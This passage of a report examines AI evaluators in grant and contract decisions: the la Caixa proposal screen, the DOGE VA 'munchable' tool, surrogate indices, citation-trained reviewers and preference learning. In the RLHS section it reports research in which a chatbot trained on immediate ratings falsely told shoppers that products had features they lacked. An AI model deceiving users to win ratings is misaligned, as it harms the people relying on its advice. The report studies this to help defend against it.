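| Later round | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |

The trial is the most informative of the three because the foundation still gave every proposal a full review, including the 86 that the screen would have removed. One of those 86 won a grant. If about 6% of all proposals won that year, 86 chosen at random would have included about five winners. The screen was therefore probably better than chance, but a foundation employee overstated its accuracy when she said that the proposals removed in the later round had "no chance of being finally selected".

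The winner that the screen would have removed was very different from the projects that usually succeed, and the full reviewers were divided because some thought its impact was too local. It doesn't fit Owocki's description very well, since a local benefit is close to the opposite of a diffuse one. The case is evidence that the screen can drop unusual projects, at least when the human evaluators agree with it.

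Both evaluators also voted to discard another eventual winner, one of 13 proposals that the foundation had mixed into the pile even though the models hadn't flagged them. In live use the evaluators would never have seen it, so the mistake was entirely theirs. They worried that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal would influence them. The foundation replied that a needless rescue is much less serious than a wrong removal, so they should rescue any proposal they had doubts about. They did rescue a larger share in the live rounds.

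Carbonell Cortés and colleagues also describe the foundation's plan to retrain the models every year, using proposals that the screen had removed as examples of the bottom class even though no reviewer had scored them. If the screen wrongly removed an unusual proposal, the models could then learn to rate similar proposals as weak, which would prolong the mistake. Human experts check the training data and may catch some of these errors.

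The screen was still in use in 2025, when a conference abstract by Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz described it as part of a "content eligibility" check. The 2024 paper had argued that applicants must be able to contest a removal, but the “la Caixa” Foundation's guidelines for its 2026 call allow no appeal when the eligibility process dismisses a proposal. If that rule covers the AI screen, as seems likely, applicants still can't challenge its decisions.

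### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has about 76,000, for everything from hospital supplies to research support. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), began work there on 17 March and wrote an AI tool the next day to find contracts that the VA could cancel, which he labelled "munchable". ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts the tool had flagged.

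The tool gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia's instructions, included in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's analysis, ranked contracts by their distance from a patient. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and level 1 was necessary consultants whose work the VA couldn't do itself. The model was told to spare both and to mark as munchable anything at level 2 or above, meaning "multiple layers removed from veterans care".

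Under the instructions, indirect value was therefore a reason to cancel. A hospital's internet connection is at level 2 or beyond because it helps every patient a little without treating any of them. The experts ProPublica consulted pointed out that doctors and nurses need a lot of support to do their work.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia passed the list to VA staff and said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. One paid for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop better cancer treatments, and another for tools to measure and improve nursing care. This overlap doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations, since the VA was reviewing all its contracts anyway.

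ProPublica published some of the model's reasons, which help to show why it missed indirect value. The model flagged a contract for internet service on the grounds that it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that the VA could probably do the work itself. The model had correctly identified the contract's purpose, so reading the remaining pages probably wouldn't have changed the result. The fault was mainly in the instructions, which were also inconsistent. Elsewhere in them, Lavingia had told the model to keep IT infrastructure that directly supported patient care, and a better model might have given that line more weight.

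Another flagged contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices, and Lavingia's instructions exempted the maintenance of critical medical equipment. But the model entered "not found" in every field, then labeled the contract munchable because it had no evidence of a link to essential care. The information was missing because of either the 10,000-character limit or some other fault in reading the file. The model made the problem worse by treating missing evidence as evidence against the contract, just as a blank was treated as a zero in the example of the hospice chaplain's comfort score.

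The flagged audit contracts look more like model errors. Lavingia had listed many kinds of audit and compliance work as important exceptions, but the model still flagged many such contracts. One of its responses described the services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but recommended cancellation because they were a "soft service". The instructions were to cancel soft services, but the exceptions should have taken priority.

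The tool also got prices wrong, valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. An inflated price can make a useful contract look like poor value even if the evaluator judges its benefits correctly. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these pricing errors. He had also clarified the instructions after earlier mistakes, but ProPublica found that every clarification dealt with cases where the model hadn't flagged enough. Correcting an evaluator only when it is too generous will probably make it too harsh.

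We can't tell from these examples how often each fault occurred, because ProPublica picked them to illustrate the problems. Lavingia published a version of his script, so a researcher with the contracts could rerun it, changing the level 2 rule, the amount of text and the model one at a time. If the internet contract survived only when the rule changed, that would show the rule was at fault in that case.

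Lavingia acknowledged the flaws, blamed them on a lack of time and proper tools, and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and told ProPublica that decisions rested on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by staff, including experts responsible for the contracts. He said that ending the contracts would not harm veterans' care, benefits or services.

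It is unclear how much protection those reviews gave. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, barely enough to explain how an internet connection or an audit eventually helps a patient. In September 2026, the VA's inspector general reviewed the wider contract-cutting effort and found that the reviews happened under strict deadlines but generally followed the rules for ending contracts (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*).

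People and ordinary software made large errors in that effort too. According to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026), the VA told Congress in May 2025 that it had ended 446 contract actions worth $120.9 billion. The inspector general found that the VA had never ended 78 of them, and that one contract listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. A VA official said a department dashboard had miscalculated the values. The inspector general put the campaign's total at 435 contract actions worth about $1.1 billion, but this doesn't show how many cancellations started with Lavingia's list.

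### What would the rejected projects have achieved?

The rules, inputs and reasons behind these decisions are often on record. These records can show how an evaluator overlooked value, but rarely how much. At a forum held by members of Congress, Benjamin Ambrose said he had fixed glitches between VA systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits, under a contract that was later cancelled. He said nobody was left at the VA to do this work. The VA maintains that the cancellations did no harm. To settle the dispute, someone would have to count the veterans who lost benefits and work out how many Ambrose would have helped.

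la Caixa's trial comes closest to such a record, but it shows only which proposals a later panel chose. It says nothing about what the other 85 would have achieved with a grant. If the screen and the panel both undervalue slow research, a slow proposal that deserved funding would count as a correct rejection.

Even checking the screen against reviewers takes work. In the later round, the foundation removed 76 proposals and sent 638 to peer review. Also sending a random ten of the 76 would have added less than 2% to the reviewers' workload. But if only one removed proposal in 86 is a future winner, as in the trial, reviewers checking ten per round would find one about every nine rounds. Reviewing all 76 would find mistakes much faster, but it would add 12% to the workload and cancel the reduction the screen was meant to provide.

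## Can early results stand in for long-term value?

A funder must choose projects before it knows what they will achieve, and a slow project's results may take decades. Anyone who trains an AI evaluator has the same problem, because a model can learn to predict a twenty-year outcome only from projects that started at least twenty years ago. Many funders therefore rely on a surrogate, an early outcome used to predict a later one. Cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival, and schools use test scores to predict earnings. With a good surrogate, an evaluator could give credit to the slow project that scored zero in a two-year window.

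### Early results taken at face value

In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government paid for job training under the Job Training Partnership Act. It judged training centres by measures such as participants' employment rate and hourly wage when they left and 13 weeks later. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, tested whether these measures predicted how much the training helped. They used data from an experiment at 16 of the more than 600 centres. The experiment randomly gave some accepted applicants access to the programme and excluded the others for 18 months.

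An experiment like this shows the average effect on a group, not the effect on each person. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted the participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, recent employment and training centre. They checked whether the groups with the best early results were also those in which the programme had raised earnings and employment most after 18 and 30 months.

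The early measures were poor predictors of the later effects. Comparing four early measures with four later effects, separately for men and women, gave 32 results. The relationship was negative in 20 of them, including 15 of the 16 for women, and no early measure explained more than 12.5% of the variation in a later effect. But only one of the 32 results was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. The evidence that the early measures were nearly useless is therefore stronger than the evidence that better early results meant worse later effects. Four of the six similar studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed reached much the same conclusion, and the other two had mixed results.

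One likely reason is that the government measured how well people were doing, not how much of that was due to the training. Suppose one trainee leaves with a job at $15 an hour that she would have found anyway, while another earns $10 an hour instead of the $6 she would have earned without the training. The first trainee makes the centre look better, although the programme did nothing for her.

A control group solves that problem, but a project can have a real effect on the early measure and still do little for the later one. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in compulsory courses. All introductory calculus classes have the same syllabus and exams, and the professors mark the exams together, so a lenient marker can't do much to raise her own students' scores. Students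 must then take more advanced courses that build on calculus.

Having a calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's calculus score by 0.05 standard deviations. Calculus professors affected scores in later courses by about as much, but those who did best on one measure tended to do badly on the other (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68). The professor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh for calculus scores and sixth in student evaluations. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may stick more closely to the material on the exam, which all the professors see in advance.

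The −0.68 correlation may overstate the conflict because it compares rankings of uncertain estimates. The variances and covariance in the study's main statistical model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error wide enough to allow a strong relationship in either direction. Some further evidence for the conflict is that students of professors with more than three years' experience scored lower in calculus but did better in later courses, and both differences were statistically significant.

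### How a surrogate index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the late one. One of their examples is a programme that changes class sizes, where the policy maker cares about high-school graduation but has only test scores so far. In the simplest version, the method has three steps:

1. Take older data on students whose test scores and graduation are both on record, and estimate how much the chance of graduating rises with each extra point in maths and in reading.
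2. Run a trial of the new programme and measure its effect on each score.
3. Multiply each effect by the matching figure from the older data, and add the results.

If an extra point goes with a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the graduation rate for maths and 0.2 for reading, and the programme adds 5 points in maths and 10 in reading, then

predicted effect on graduation = (0.4 × 5) + (0.2 × 10) = 4 percentage points

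The older data don't have to include anyone who took part in the new programme. The method weights maths and reading by how well each is estimated to predict graduation, rather than by a committee's opinion of their relative importance. More generally, the surrogate index is the average late outcome among people with the same early outcomes and background, and it can allow for nonlinear relationships.

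The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. Below, W records whether a student was in the programme, S is her early outcomes, Y is the late outcome and X is her background. P is the dataset she belongs to, with E for the trial. ⊥ means "gives no information about", and the vertical bar means "once we know".

The first assumption, unconfoundedness, is about the trial:

W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E

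Y(1) and Y(0) are the late outcomes a student would have with and without the programme, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding early outcomes. The assumption, which random assignment guarantees, is that among students with the same background, those in the programme weren't already likely to do better or worse than the others.

The second assumption is surrogacy:

W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E

Once we know a student's scores and background, learning that she was in a small class shouldn't change our estimate of her chance of graduating. This assumption fails if small classes also improve her behaviour or confidence in ways the tests don't capture. Using several surrogates makes the assumption more plausible, because together they cover more of the ways a programme can work.

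The third assumption is comparability:

P ⊥ Y | S, X

Students with the same scores and background must be equally likely to graduate in the old data and in the new trial. This is doubtful in an example from the World Bank's Development Impact blog, where a researcher measures a training programme's early effects in Guatemala but uses Mexican records to work out how early employment predicts later employment. The older data also have to include people with early outcomes like those in the trial.

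A funder can't check surrogacy with these two datasets, because neither contains both the programme and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy fails and the late outcome can be any number, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. The funder can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the surrogates miss. For example, if it believes the programme changes graduation by at most 3 points through routes other than test scores, and the other assumptions hold, a predicted effect of 4 points means a true effect between 1 and 7.

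### The test on a job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In a trial in Riverside, 4,405 people could use the programme and 1,040 could not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them. They used 13,725 people from trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as their older data, ignoring who had been in the programme there. With a year and a half of records on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they got an estimate close to the true nine-year effect. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the later results themselves, a reduction that would otherwise take a trial with about 2.4 times as many people. The estimate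 is more precise because it leaves out the ups and downs in later employment that the early outcomes don't predict.

Some features made this an easy test. The first year and a half makes up a sixth of the nine-year average that the researchers were predicting, and early employment is an obvious predictor of later employment. But the prediction also worked even though Riverside told people to take any job they could find while the other places put more emphasis on training, which made the test harder.

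The early measures that failed in the study by Heckman and colleagues were also about employment and pay. The study by Athey and colleagues differed mainly in comparing participants with a control group and using older data to work out how much each early result should count. So for a grant evaluator, a chart of a project's users is a poor surrogate unless somebody estimates how many of those users the grant brought in.

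### The surrogate paradox

A project can improve an early measure that reliably predicts the late outcome and still make the late outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose a funder wants software libraries to be secure and well maintained in ten years, and uses growth in first-year downloads as its early measure, or surrogate. It gives grants for new features, which attract downloads but leave maintainers less time for security fixes.

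| | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries whose downloads grow | 40% | 60% |
| Growing libraries still well maintained after ten years | 80% | 70% |
| Other libraries still well maintained after ten years | 50% | 40% |
| All libraries still well maintained after ten years | 62% | 58% |

The grant increases the share of growing libraries from 40% to 60%. With or without the grant, growing libraries are 30 percentage points more likely than others to be well maintained in ten years. An evaluator that had only the old rates, 80% for growing libraries and 50% for the rest, would predict that 68% of the funded libraries would be well maintained, a gain of 6 points. In fact 58% are, a loss of 4 points.

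Surrogacy fails here because two libraries with the same download growth have different prospects if only one took the grant. The lost security work takes 10 points from every funded library, and downloads don't reflect it. More download data would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer, but adding a second surrogate, such as the time a maintainer takes to fix reported bugs, would probably reveal the problem.

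### How online platforms predict the long term

Online platforms want to know whether a change to their recommendations will keep people satisfied for years, but most of their experiments last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes several ways to estimate long-term effects from short experiments. The simplest is the "autosurrogate", where a company multiplies the short-run effect on a metric by a conversion factor. If past effects on viewing time typically shrank by half, a 2% rise in the first week becomes a forecast of 1%. A company may also build a single metric from one or more surrogates and use it to decide whether the change counts as a success.

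Clicks are a well-known example of a surrogate that can mislead. Athey and colleagues explain that people who click on an informative advert are more likely to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. If the company then switches to clickbait, clicks rise but interest in the product doesn't. They suggest adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate, which should reduce the error.

Even a signal that no one has manipulated can mislead if something else causes both the signal and the outcome. People who love a video site watch more and stay subscribed for longer, so viewing time predicts loyalty. But automatically playing the next video may increase viewing time without making anyone more loyal. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) modifies the method for cases where such a cause is missing from the data. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding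 Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) instead builds the index from many past experiments. In the video example, these would show what happened to loyalty when the company itself changed how much people watched. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (October 2026), which researchers produced with the delivery company DoorDash, also uses past experiments.

How a company uses its early data can matter as much as which data it has. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) looked at which customers a company should target with promotions. From the second month on, surrogate-index estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from estimates based on the full 18 months. But targeting policies chosen only for their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

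Platforms have two advantages over a funder of public goods. They have run many similar experiments (one evaluation of the surrogate index used 200 from Netflix alone), and they find out within a year or two who cancelled. Even then, a subscription is only a proxy for satisfaction, since some people keep paying out of habit.

### Training an evaluator on later citations

Scientific papers also have a late outcome that anyone can look up, namely how often other papers cite them. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, used citations to train an AI reviewer, in the hope that it would recognise papers that human reviewers undervalue. They started with Qwen2-7B, a small open model, and a dataset of 20,861 papers on AI. First they trained the model to imitate human reviews. Then they had it rate papers from 1 to 10 and rewarded it according to the citations each paper later received:

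target rating = citations ÷ 5, up to a maximum of 10

reward = 10 − 1.8 × (gap between rating and target) + bonus

ReviewGuard received a 4-point bonus for giving at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. The researchers tested it on papers that one conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.681 for the version that only imitated reviewers and 0.492 for the reviewers' own ratings.

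An editor can't use the result for those 1,000 papers as a guide to everyday performance, because nobody knows in advance which rejected papers will be cited most. The correlation on all 2,365 papers in the group was 0.612, which still leaves out the thousands of rejected papers that the researchers couldn't match to a later publication. For the 1,000 most cited papers that conferences had accepted, the correlation was 0.427, compared with 0.18 for human reviewers.

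ReviewGuard also rated 10.2% of the high-impact rejected papers 7 or higher, compared with 1.8% for human reviewers, but it still missed about nine in ten. Part of the improvement may come from higher scoring overall, because ReviewGuard's ratings of the 1,000 papers averaged nearly a point above the reviewers'. Knowing how many ordinary papers it also rated 7 or higher would help test this.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. ReviewGuard's correlation is 0.776 instead of 0.427 in a comparison with other AI models, which Rasool and colleagues say used accepted papers. The human figure of 0.492 also looks too high, because reviewers gave the most cited tenth of the papers an average of 5.32 and the least cited tenth 5.06, with no clear trend in between. If the true human figure is lower, ReviewGuard's advantage is larger than reported, but the inconsistencies are a reason to wait until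 someone else repeats the test.

As in Akella and colleagues' citation comparison, hindsight may have helped the model. Qwen2 came out in 2024, and several of the papers that Rasool and colleagues present as successes appeared online in 2023 before going to a conference in 2024. The researchers kept the test papers out of their own training data but had no control over the data already used to train Qwen2.

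A more basic problem is that citations are themselves a metric. A careful replication or a widely used piece of software may get few citations relative to its usefulness. Citation habits also differ between subfields, and the reward doesn't adjust for this. Rasool and colleagues accept that citations are a noisy measure and warn that misuse could encourage researchers to chase them. The successes they list include two papers on fashionable topics: a benchmark for AI models that combine images and text, which now has 1,618 citations, and a method for getting chatbots to break their rules, which has 1,037. ReviewGuard may partly be predicting which topics will be popular, because the researchers leave for later work a comparison with a simple formula that predicts citations from basic facts about a paper.

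The outcome is also fairly short-term. The model's instructions are to judge a paper's influence over the next 5 to 10 years, but the researchers say they standardised citations to the first two years after publication. The test papers date from 2024 and 2025, and the citation counts from December 2025, so some papers had less than two years to collect citations. A paper that the field ignored for ten years and then relied on would look like a failure.

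Still, the experiment shows that the training target matters. In a separate check on validation data, the correlation with citations was 0.461 with the citation reward and 0.279 without it. An evaluator doesn't have to copy the preferences of past reviewers if its developers have a later outcome to train it on. For slow projects, they would need an outcome measured much later than two years.

### Which projects have a usable past

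A surrogate index works best for a new version of something familiar. Job training qualifies because there are many past programmes and governments keep employment records. Software libraries could partly qualify. A funder could take libraries from fifteen years ago, record how many projects adopted each one in its first two years and how quickly its maintainers fixed bugs, and check which of these early signs predicted how many products depend on the library now. A new library with few users but the right early signs could then get a high score. The funder would need to include libraries that people later abandoned, or it would learn only from those that stayed in use.

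The method helps somewhat with diffuse benefits. If a surrogate index cut the standard error by 35%, as it did for GAIN, the trial that needed 157,000 people per group to detect a benefit of $1 per person would need about 66,000, which is still far more than most funders would pay for. The method can't help evaluate the hospice chaplain's work, because there is no later number for an early one to predict.

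Unprecedented projects are the hardest case. The first team to work on a new kind of vaccine or a new field of mathematics has no predecessors with recorded outcomes, and projects in other fields are too different for the comparability assumption to hold. An evaluator can still make a prediction, but it will depend on whichever older projects the new one happens to resemble.

Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a library of surrogate indices, each tested against real long-term results, and Opportunity Insights' *The Surrogate Index* invites contributions to a public one. A funder could prepare for this by recording the same early outcomes for every applicant, including those it rejects, and checking on them years later. If it started now, its first usable index for a ten-year outcome would be ready in about 2036, and by then the link between early and late results may have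 changed.

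## Can a system learn the values its metric omits?

People who know the hospice can say whether they would rather fund the chaplain or the pump, even though no surrogate works for the chaplain, and a system can learn from their answers. Value learning like this infers what people want from their choices, comparisons or corrections, so nobody has to write it down in full.

### Learning from comparisons

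In the most widely used version, people called raters look at two options and pick the better one. The system assumes that each option has a hidden value, v, and that raters usually pick the option with the higher value but sometimes make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two values into a probability:

P(A over B) = e^(v_A) ÷ (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B))

If A and B have the same value, raters pick A half the time. If A's value is higher by 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. These percentages depend only on the gap between the two values, so adding 10 to every value doesn't change them.

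A computer fits the values by searching for those that make the raters' choices most likely. If 73 out of 100 raters pick the library over the app, the best-fitting gap between their values is ln(73 ÷ 27), or about 1. If raters also pick the app over a game 73% of the time, the model puts the library about 2 above the game and predicts that raters would pick the library over the game 88% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two.

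To score a project that no rater has seen, the system has to learn what the preferred projects have in common, so engineers train a model to estimate v from a project's description. AI companies do much the same in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. Raters compare the chatbot's answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and engineers adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Deep Funding's jurors also compare projects in pairs.

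Learning from raters' choices can repair an objective that leaves something out. If raters who understand software keep choosing projects that other products depend on, the model learns to value such projects more highly, without anyone having to write a term for that dependence.

But if the model's only inputs are downloads and monthly users, a vital library and an abandoned app may have the same numbers, and the model will give both a value between their true values. An LLM that reads the whole proposal could tell them apart if the maintainer mentioned who uses the library.

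### What the model inherits from its raters

The formula treats raters' mistakes as random, so mistakes cancel out over many comparisons unless raters share a bias. Suppose raters favour numbers, as people did in the hotel experiment, and pick a quantified project over an equally good unquantified one 60% of the time. The model then learns to score the quantified project ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 higher.

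More data makes this error look more certain. After 100 such comparisons, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.40 either way, so an engineer might still suspect that the true gap is zero. After 10,000, the margin is 0.04, and the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to a difference in value that doesn't exist.

The funding decision can then exaggerate the bias. The raters picked the project without numbers 40% of the time, but a funder that always chooses the higher score will never pick it over an equally good project with numbers. To win, it has to be better by more than 0.41, which means that raters who saw both projects in the same format would prefer it more than 60% of the time.

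A funder could measure this bias by swapping which project has the numbers, and then subtract it from the scores. But the funder would have to know which bias to look for and decide that the pattern is a bias. It can't tell from the choices whether raters are misled by numbers or have good reason to trust projects that report their results.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more extreme version of this problem. Earlier work showed that a system that favours simple explanations still can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get what they want least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that many errors come from limited time and attention, and therefore giving more weight to choices people made after longer thought. A funder could give some raters two minutes per pair and others half an hour. If the raters with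 more time showed a weaker preference for numbers, that preference would look more like a shortcut than a considered view.

A 60% majority can also come from honest disagreement. Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer the pump and 40 think the chaplain is far more important. The comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels, so the pump again gets a lead of 0.41. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that pooling many people's comparisons in RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking.

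### Treating the metric as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the objective a designer wrote down as evidence about what she wanted in the situations she had in mind, and leaves open what she would want in others.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground that has no lava and doesn't think to mention lava in its objective. On that ground the robot would have behaved the same way whatever weight she had given to lava, so it can't conclude from her objective that lava is harmless. The method expresses this as

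P(stated objective, given the true one) ∝ e^(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the familiar setting)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β describes how good the designer is at writing objectives. Working backwards with Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true objective. The robot draws a sample of these and chooses the route with the best worst-case score across the sample.

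Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the objective literally, even when the designer hadn't given them a way to recognise lava. The method did less well when software first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target, because the software could label lava as a target. A grant evaluator that first sorts proposals into familiar categories could make a similar mistake and judge a library as if it were an app with few users.

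The same reasoning applies to a funder that scores projects by their number of users. Suppose it chose this metric after looking at past rounds that contained only apps that no other product depended on. Giving weight to dependent products would not have changed those rankings, so the system assigns equal probability to weights of 0, 1 and 2. The new round includes an app with 5 units of users and no dependent products, and a library with 1 unit of users and 5 units of dependent products.

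| Weight on dependent products | App's score | Library's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the metric taken literally) | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Average | 5 | 6 |
| Worst case | 5 | 1 |

An evaluator that goes by the average outcome will fund the library, while a cautious one that goes by the worst case will fund the app, as the literal metric would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation: a robot that avoids the unfamiliar will avoid lava, but it will also miss "a giant pot of gold". Extreme caution makes sense when one mistake destroys the robot, but less so for a funder that gives many small grants, because the worst direct result of funding the library is usually that the money does little good.

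The cautious choice also depends on what the evaluator compares each project with. An evaluator whose default is the app keeps the app, because the library is worse by 4 in the worst case, while one whose default is the library keeps the library, because the app is worse by 6 in the worst case. The default wins unless the other project is better under every weight. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists comparison with a baseline as one way to plan cautiously. In preliminary tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots did best when the baseline was the average of what they would have met on familiar ground. A funder that used the same kind of baseline would favour projects like the ones it already funds.

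Asking the funder is probably a better way to handle the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key. Here the system only needs to ask whether a dependent product matters at least as much as a user. If the funder says yes, the library ranks first under every weight that is still possible.

The system won't query the funder if its confidence in an answer is already high. Suppose past rounds had included many libraries and the funder still counted only users. The system would infer that dependent products hardly matter, even if the funder had overlooked them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model designers' errors as random and leave systematic errors for later work.

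### Revising the metric as results come in

A funder could also correct its metric after seeing the results. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimiser off.

Without further assumptions, the person can't guarantee any gain, and can only be sure of avoiding a loss by switching the optimiser off at the start. If left on, the optimiser might destroy a large amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser doesn't waste resources. The person can then make progress by choosing a proxy made up of the attributes that currently add the most true value for the resources they use.

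In the recommender example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so spending slightly more resources on an attribute raises true value at a rate of 1 ÷ (2 × its current level). At the start, this rate is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality, both at 1, and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, both at 7. The designers are therefore right to begin with a proxy of ad revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a rate of 0.1, and moving resources between them no longer raises true value. If a person stops the optimiser there, true value stays at 20 instead of falling to 14.1.

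This works only if the optimiser changes the world little between reviews. The person must also be able to observe all four attributes, including community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. Revising the proxy therefore helps when an objective can include only a few terms at a time, but not when nobody can observe what it omits.

Slow harms cause trouble for the same reason. Suppose a funder reviews its metric once a year. Moving money from library maintenance to apps adds 1 unit of visible good each year, but each year of neglect causes 3 units of damage that appear three years later. The first three reviews show only gains. The fourth shows the first damage, and the funder restores the money. By then it has gained 4 units, but the four years of neglect will cause 12 units of damage in total, a net loss of 8. If the damage had appeared immediately, the funder would have stopped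 after one year with a net loss of 2.

Monthly reviews of the same figures wouldn't reveal the damage any sooner. In the model, the person would see maintenance getting worse well before a security failure. A real funder would need an early sign of this decline, so it would again have to look for a good surrogate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a stronger result if the optimiser also keeps every omitted attribute constant between reviews. The person can then choose proxies that eventually lead to the best possible state. A funder could try something similar by protecting the library's existing grant while a formula divides the rest of the budget. But the funder can protect only what it knows about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to avoid affecting a large, unknown set of attributes.

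### Judging with simulated hindsight

Raters usually have to judge before they know the outcome, so their choices depend on predictions that somebody else may influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping version, the chatbot sees the features and prices of three products. The shopper needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has to ask the chatbot about it. Liang and colleagues score the result as 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product bought lacks the feature. If it has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who pays $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television was $1,000 scores 0.67.

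In ordinary training, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends. In hindsight simulation, a model first simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution, and the rater then judges with this information. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B acted as both rater and simulator in the main experiments. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train the chatbots for each task. They got these results with one chatbot, the smaller Llama-2-7B:

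| How the rater judged | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True value to the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate judgements produced a chatbot that claimed products had features they lacked. It received nearly perfect ratings, but shoppers would have been better off buying nothing.

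Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Straight after the conversation, people rated the version trained on immediate judgements 3.74 out of 5 and the version trained with hindsight 3.69. Once buyers learned whether their product had the feature they needed, the immediate version's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight version's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the immediate version and 23% for the hindsight version. The average true value was −0.16 for the immediate version and 0.43 for the hindsight version.

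A funder could use the idea by giving raters a simulated account of each project's next ten years. A rater who reads about a security failure in a neglected library may take its maintenance more seriously. However, predicting what a grant will achieve in ten years is much harder for a simulator than checking whether a television has 8K resolution.

The weaker simulator did almost as well as the large one in the shopping test. Liang and colleagues explain that engineers can keep the chatbot's words out of the simulator's input, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the prediction. This protects raters from persuasion, but gaps in the simulator can still mislead them. If the simulator doesn't account for browsers' dependence on small libraries, its forecasts will make every library look unimportant, and raters may trust those forecasts more than their own judgement.

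The length of the simulation also matters. If an outcome in year t is weighted by γ^t, a simulation that stops after year N can miss up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two options. With γ at 0.95, that is up to 86% for a simulation that stops after year 2 and up to 7% for one that stops after year 50. A short simulation therefore has much the same problem as a two-year evaluation window, while a long one requires a simulator that can predict decades ahead.

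### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. A preference shows which option someone ranks higher, but not why. One rater might pick libxml2 over the app because browsers depend on it, and another because it has been around for years. These two raters could disagree about a new library that many products already use. A model that learns only from their choices may judge that library as either rater would.

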